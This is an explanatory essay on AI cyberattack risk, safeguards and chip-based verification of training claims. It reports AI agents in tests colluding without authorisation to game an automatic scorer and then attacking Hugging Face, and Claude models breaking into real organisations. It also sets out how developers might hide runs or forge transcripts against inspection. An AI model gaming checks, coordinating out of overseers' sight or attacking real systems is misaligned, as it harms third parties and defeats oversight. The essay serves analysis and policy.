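Suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks (*N*), that 1% get past the safeguards (*b*), and that the unblocked model succeeds 30% of the time (*p*). About 3 attacks would succeed. If the same model were free to download and its safeguards easy to remove, *b* would be close to 100%, and about 300 would succeed. Capability restraint lowers *p*, safeguards lower *b*, and restricting who may use the model lowers *N*. A developer can therefore use safeguards and access limits to greatly reduce successful attacks while its model's range score keeps rising.

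The formula assumes that safeguards stop attacks at random. In practice, one person who finds a reliable way past them can reuse it and share it, so *b* can rise suddenly. An experienced attacker can also choose an easy target and correct the model's mistakes, which raises *p* above what a test of the model alone would show.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym when the models broke into Hugging Face. This is the best-documented case of a model going from a test to a real target. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without authorisation and that about 700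 of them joined the attack.

The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the tasks. Most joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make it accept those answers. A high score from such a run would have shown very little about ordinary exploit skill, and far less than the agents showed by getting into a real company's systems.

Forlini (2026) gives the sequence of events in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

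This is strong evidence about the first of the three quantities. AISI had said it could not tell how Mythos Preview would do against well-defended systems, and OpenAI's models had now succeeded against a working technology company. It is much weaker evidence about what a customer could have done. The models ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, and some had token budgets far larger than any customer could get. OpenAI says an internal prototype it never meant to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later sold, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

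The agents in this incident also shared discoveries and divided the work, which AISI's ranges and most benchmarks don't measure because they score one agent at a time. If a hundred agents can each start from what the others have learned, a single agent's success rate is a poor guide to what they can do together.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Nearly all the data came from the week of 7 to 13 July, although the agents had begun sending unauthorised messages in May. The investigators did not judge how far the breach went, how good OpenAI's safeguards were or whether OpenAI's own report was accurate. They took no payment, and said that apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The roughly 1,300 transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did and why, but readers still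 have to rely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for the extent of the damage.

### The incidents in Anthropic's transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

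In the first case, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and it then got into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real.

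Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed the relevant transcripts, which it found while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It has given METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, to investigate all four cases. An independent investigation is useful because Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, then withdrew its claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation.

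The first three incidents involved six of the runs reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. That fraction doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because nobody had told the models to attack those organisations and most runs had no reason to reach one. Someone who aimed the same models at a poorly defended company would probably succeed far more often.

Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill, so the model's part in this matters for claims of capability restraint. Opus 4.7 lagged behind Mythos Preview in advanced exploit skill, but basic techniques were enough in the first three cases. Reducing advanced exploit skill may protect a browser or an operating system, but it does little to protect a company with weak passwords.

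The incidents also make AISI's undefended ranges look less artificial. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models would behave this way. When it later recreated part of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. In the original situation, the models treated the real world as a test and behaved worse, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere.

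None of this shows that a customer could have got the same help. Anthropic checked the filters it uses on Fable 5 against the three main incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three. The company was checking its own product, but the result illustrates how much the two quantities can differ.

AISI had a similar incident in July, when Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". All three organisations had removed safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and OpenAI had also supplied very large budgets. These conditions bring scores closer to what a model can do, but they also make the tests more dangerous, so an agency that wants accurate scores needs very secure test systems.

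### What attackers have achieved

No criminal took part in those incidents. Most public evidence of deliberate misuse comes from AI companies' reports about accounts they have caught. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. The model also made things up, such as passwords that didn't work.

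The blogger foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025. The report's 2026 edition describes real incidents, including partly automated attacks by state-level groups.

The models in those campaigns were weak by current standards. Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in mid-September 2025, shortly before it released Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimates that even Sonnet 4.5, when limited to 2.5 million tokens, could reliably complete only cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That estimate could lead someone to underestimate the harm an earlier model could do, because the attackers didn't need the model to work alone for 20 hours. They could divide the attack into short pieces, check the results and try another organisation when one attempt failed.

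Much stronger models have come out since then without a publicly known catastrophe. Wiblin lists several possible reasons: safeguards may be working, most break-ins may still be undetected, criminals may be slow to change their habits, or Mythos may have been far ahead of any model criminals could get. Each of these is compatible with a high range score, so the lack of visible disasters is weak evidence that the scores are exaggerated. That evidence is slightly stronger now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, but attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no account for a developer to find.

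Threat reports also lack a comparison group. The criminal with 17 victims might have had nearly as many without Claude, or none. Researchers could measure the difference as they did in biology, by giving some people a model and others only the internet. If both groups attacked a range with working defences, the result would be closer to the third quantity than any score for a model working alone, because it would include the skill of the person using the model.

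## Checking restraint by counting computing power

Government testers can measure only the models that developers give them or that anyone can download. A developer could hand over a restrained model and keep a stronger one for itself, and tests on a cyber range would not reveal it. Training the stronger model would leave physical traces, because a large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several ways of using those chips to check whether a company is keeping its promises, but nobody has yet built a complete version of any of them.

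### How many chips a training run needs

The size of a run determines how many chips it needs:

chips = operations in the run / (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. The last row of the table assumes a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

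| | Large pretraining run | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Chips and time | 29,000 for 100 days | 1,000 for 29 days |
| Price of the chips | About $900 million | About $31 million |
| Rent for the run | About $140 million | About $1.4 million |

The larger run is hard to hide. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, the run needs about 40 megawatts, and therefore a large site and many suppliers. The smaller run fits in a small part of a data centre the company already uses. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The rent for the smaller run is about one seven-thousandth of that, so it would not stand out in the company's accounts.

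### Inspecting the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a five-step scheme for catching a developer that will cheat only if it can still look honest.

1. Software built into each chip interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's parameters then in its memory. The software computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint like the ones Anthropic published for unrepaired flaws, and stores it where the chip's owner can't alter it. The developer keeps the copy itself.
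2. For every run, the developer also keeps a transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and full sets of parameters saved along the way.
3. Governments maintain a register of who owns each chip. Inspectors choose chips from it at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer must match every hash to a transcript. A hash that fits no declared run is evidence of a secret one.
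5. Inspectors restart the declared training from a few of the saved points, continue for a short stretch, and check that they get nearly the same parameters as the developer did.

The snapshots must be taken at random times because a developer who knew the timing could substitute parameters that reveal no violation just beforehand. Inspectors repeat only short stretches because repeating a whole run would take as much computing power as the original. Even two honest repetitions diverge over time because of tiny differences in the hardware.

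Random inspection works well against large runs. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of a secret run is

*q* = (chips in the run / all the company's chips) × (1 − *e*^(−*ft*))

where *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and *t* is how many days the run has lasted. To catch the run with probability *P*, inspectors must check

*s* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *q*)

chips. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in a month-long run would hold one. Suppose that a company owns 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching it. Thirty days into the run of 10²⁶ operations, they would need to inspect 8 chips. For the run of 10²⁴, they would need about 240, or about 2,400 if the company owned a million chips. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the company, because inspectors come back every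 month and get more chances to find one.

Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. The estimate assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, so a larger stock would require more inspectors.

Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip's software to tell AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, owners will have to keep some chips out of the scheme, and inspectors will be able to prove only that no forbidden run took place on the rest. The fifth step is also unfinished. A developer that had carried out a forbidden run could try to construct a false transcript that ends in the same parameters, and might spend more on the forgery than on the run itself. Shavit left a secure defence against this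 to later work.

### Proving which data went into a model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for false transcripts. They found that a language model briefly remembers the text it has just processed, and measured the effect as

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the text in question

Suppose the average loss on unseen text stays at 3.20, while a declared document's loss falls from 3.20 to 3.05 over a stretch of training. Memorization has risen from 0 to 0.15, which suggests that the developer used the document during that stretch. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

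A developer might still invent a data set afterwards that seems to fit. To prevent this, the protocol computes a hash of the whole data set and uses it to set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single character produces a completely different order, which no longer matches the saved parameters.

Choi and colleagues simulated several frauds on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Their tests detected when the simulated developer joined two separate runs, made up intermediate parameters, or skipped part of the declared data. They also saw the memorization effect, more clearly, in models with up to 1 billion parameters. All these models are tiny by current standards.

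Undeclared data is harder to catch, because inspectors can't test a model's memory of documents they don't know about. In one simulation, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one of the run's 18 segments. The parameters changed more than usual in that segment, and retraining the segment exposed the addition. But they warn that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could go undetected.

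Suppose a large training run has 1,000 segments and the developer hides exploit code in 5 of them, with too little in each for any to stand out. If inspectors retrain 20 segments chosen at random, they have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the five. For a 90% chance, they would need to retrain about 370, more than a third of the run.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. It requires the training data to be chosen before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during training by attempting tasks.

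### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine several methods so that one failure doesn't ruin the whole check. Inspectors need to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Because a cheat will exploit whichever of these is easiest to get around, Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each meant to cover all four points: security features inside chips, devices that read traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

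The table shows how far each part had got by July 2025, along with the proposals from 2023.

| Part | State in July 2025 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | On sale; AISI had used some in a trial of confidential testing with Anthropic | Researchers on small budgets have broken similar features |
| Signed certificates of what a chip computed | Limited open-source version | Making sure the owner can't leave some work uncertified |
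| Retraining segments and testing memorization | Experiments on small models | Reinforcement learning and small additions of data |
| Random snapshots of parameters | Design | Telling AI training from other work |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Design | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that account for a chip's work | Design | Inferring the number of operations from power use |
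| International register of AI chips | Design | Finding the chips already sold |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | In use in other fields | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

Only the methods in the last row were close to ready, and evaluators with staff access already use interviews. These methods work because large projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to report it.

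The technical layers would not depend on staff, but they could be expensive. If the security features in existing chips prove too weak, owners might have to replace millions of chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors avoid this expense but measure less precisely. If they can account for 95% of the work done by 100,000 chips, the remaining 5% over 100 days comes to 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for 17 further-training runs of 10²⁴ operations but not for one run of 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the claims don't cover a run that uses 1,000 chips for 29 days.

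### A draft treaty with a much lower limit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the realistic speed used above, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

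Even limits this low would not be enough for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. The size of the chip clusters that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

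The treaty is only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. It would also require much more restraint than AI companies have promised, since it would rule out new versions of all their leading models.

### Can these methods show that a skill is missing?

Counting computing power is a good way to check claims about pace. If a company says it has postponed a large pretraining run, inspectors can look for the tens of thousands of chips such a run would occupy. But they can't tell from the count what a model learned. Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on the same chips for the same time whether or not the practice tasks included exploits.

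A developer could also add the skill later, with a much smaller training run. Z.ai got all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 from later training. In biology, O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/800 of the level at which the draft treaty starts monitoring. Retraining a model a hundred times larger on the same number of tokens would still fall below that level.

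Proofs about training data come closer to what an outsider wants to know. Shavit lists several things inspectors could learn from a genuine transcript, including whether the training text contained exploit code and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. Such a proof could work fairly well for checking that a developer filtered out biology data. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of documents. If a developer claimed to have removed that much but secretly kept it, nearly every segment of the training run would contain undeclared text, and repeating the training on a few random segments should reveal it. A developer that removed most of the material and kept only the most dangerous documents would be much harder to catch.

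The method is less useful for cybersecurity, because Anthropic's claim about Opus 5 mainly concerns the tasks used in reinforcement learning, which the protocol doesn't cover. The developer might partly solve this by publishing a hash of each batch of tasks before training on it. Choi and colleagues describe something similar for data that arrives in batches. Inspectors could later ask to see a sample and confirm that the developer had not changed it, but they would also need records from the chips to show that it had used no other tasks.

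Even a perfect proof would show only that Anthropic had left security exercises out of training. Anthropic says Opus 5 learned to build exploits without them, so a potential victim would still need someone to test the model.

### What a proof gives away

Inspectors who use the protocol need the developer's training data, code and parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, warns that developers may be unwilling to reveal their transcripts for commercial reasons.

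Shavit proposes a small computing cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the inspectors only a hash of its transcript. Later it loads the transcript into the cluster, where the inspectors' programs check that it matches the hash, repeat parts of the training and test whether the run followed the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and guard the machines while the developer controls what information leaves, which might be only a pass or a fail.

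A thousand yes-or-no answers amount to 125 bytes, far too little data to leak a model. But a single answer can reveal something valuable, such as whether a developer spends more than half its training on reinforcement learning. The developer would therefore want to approve every question in advance.

This makes it hard to check, for example, whether any task taught hacking. The two sides would have to agree on a program that recognises such tasks, and the inspectors could not read the doubtful cases unless the developer let them. Evaluators with staff access could read and judge those cases, but the developer would have to trust them with its secrets and the public would have to trust their verdict.

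### Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs

Schemes that look for large training runs are less useful if developers can build dangerous models with small ones. When Kaplan revealed on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, some readers concluded that developers could already do this.

The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used to train Claude. He added that some models had used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could therefore miss capable models. Anthropic had supported that threshold in California's SB 53 as a starting point, but since June has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵.

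Outsiders can't check the disclosure. Anthropic has some reason to understate its computing power, since a low figure makes its researchers look efficient. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. Anthropic could support its claim by publishing hashes of the transcripts of its large runs, as Shavit suggests companies do. An auditor could later use the hashes to confirm how much computing power each declared model had taken, but they wouldn't show whether Anthropic had trained other models without declaring them.

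In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news "really bad" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal for developers to share new training methods publicly. backslashN says this was supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit those methods. If a frontier model needs less computing power than the planners assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could soon become dangerous.

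Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" still allows the strongest models to have used more. As an example, Nesov supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods have cut the computing needed to a third, so matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. These figures are guesses, based partly on what Anthropic charges for its models. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause could not last as long, a more limited conclusion than backslashN's.

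That conclusion seems about right. A run of 10²⁶ operations still needs 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ needs 2,900. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching the smaller run by checking about 80 of a company's 100,000 chips. The disclosure is therefore a bigger problem for laws that start at 10²⁶ than for verification, and the draft treaty's limit is already a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴. But the disclosure suggests inspectors have less time before the runs they need to find become too small to detect. If the computing power required falls to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁴ in just over four years. If it falls to a sixth each year, the same drop will take about two and a half years.

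A model's total can also leave out some of the computing power behind it. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos 5, meaning that it learned from the larger model. If so, a secret project starting from scratch would need more computing power than Opus 4.8's total implies. A project that started from a downloaded model such as GLM-5.3 could need much less, and inspectors looking only for large runs would miss it.

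Limits on single runs also leave most of a company's computing power unrestricted. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. A cap on all research computing would cover more of it, but companies would have to agree on what counts as research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a definition.

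Inspectors could more easily check for the pretraining run that Anthropic postponed to January. Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would occupy about 430,000 H100s for 100 days, or fewer chips of a newer type. If Anthropic started early, inspectors with access to its chips would almost certainly notice. They would have much more trouble measuring the smaller experiments that continue during the delay.
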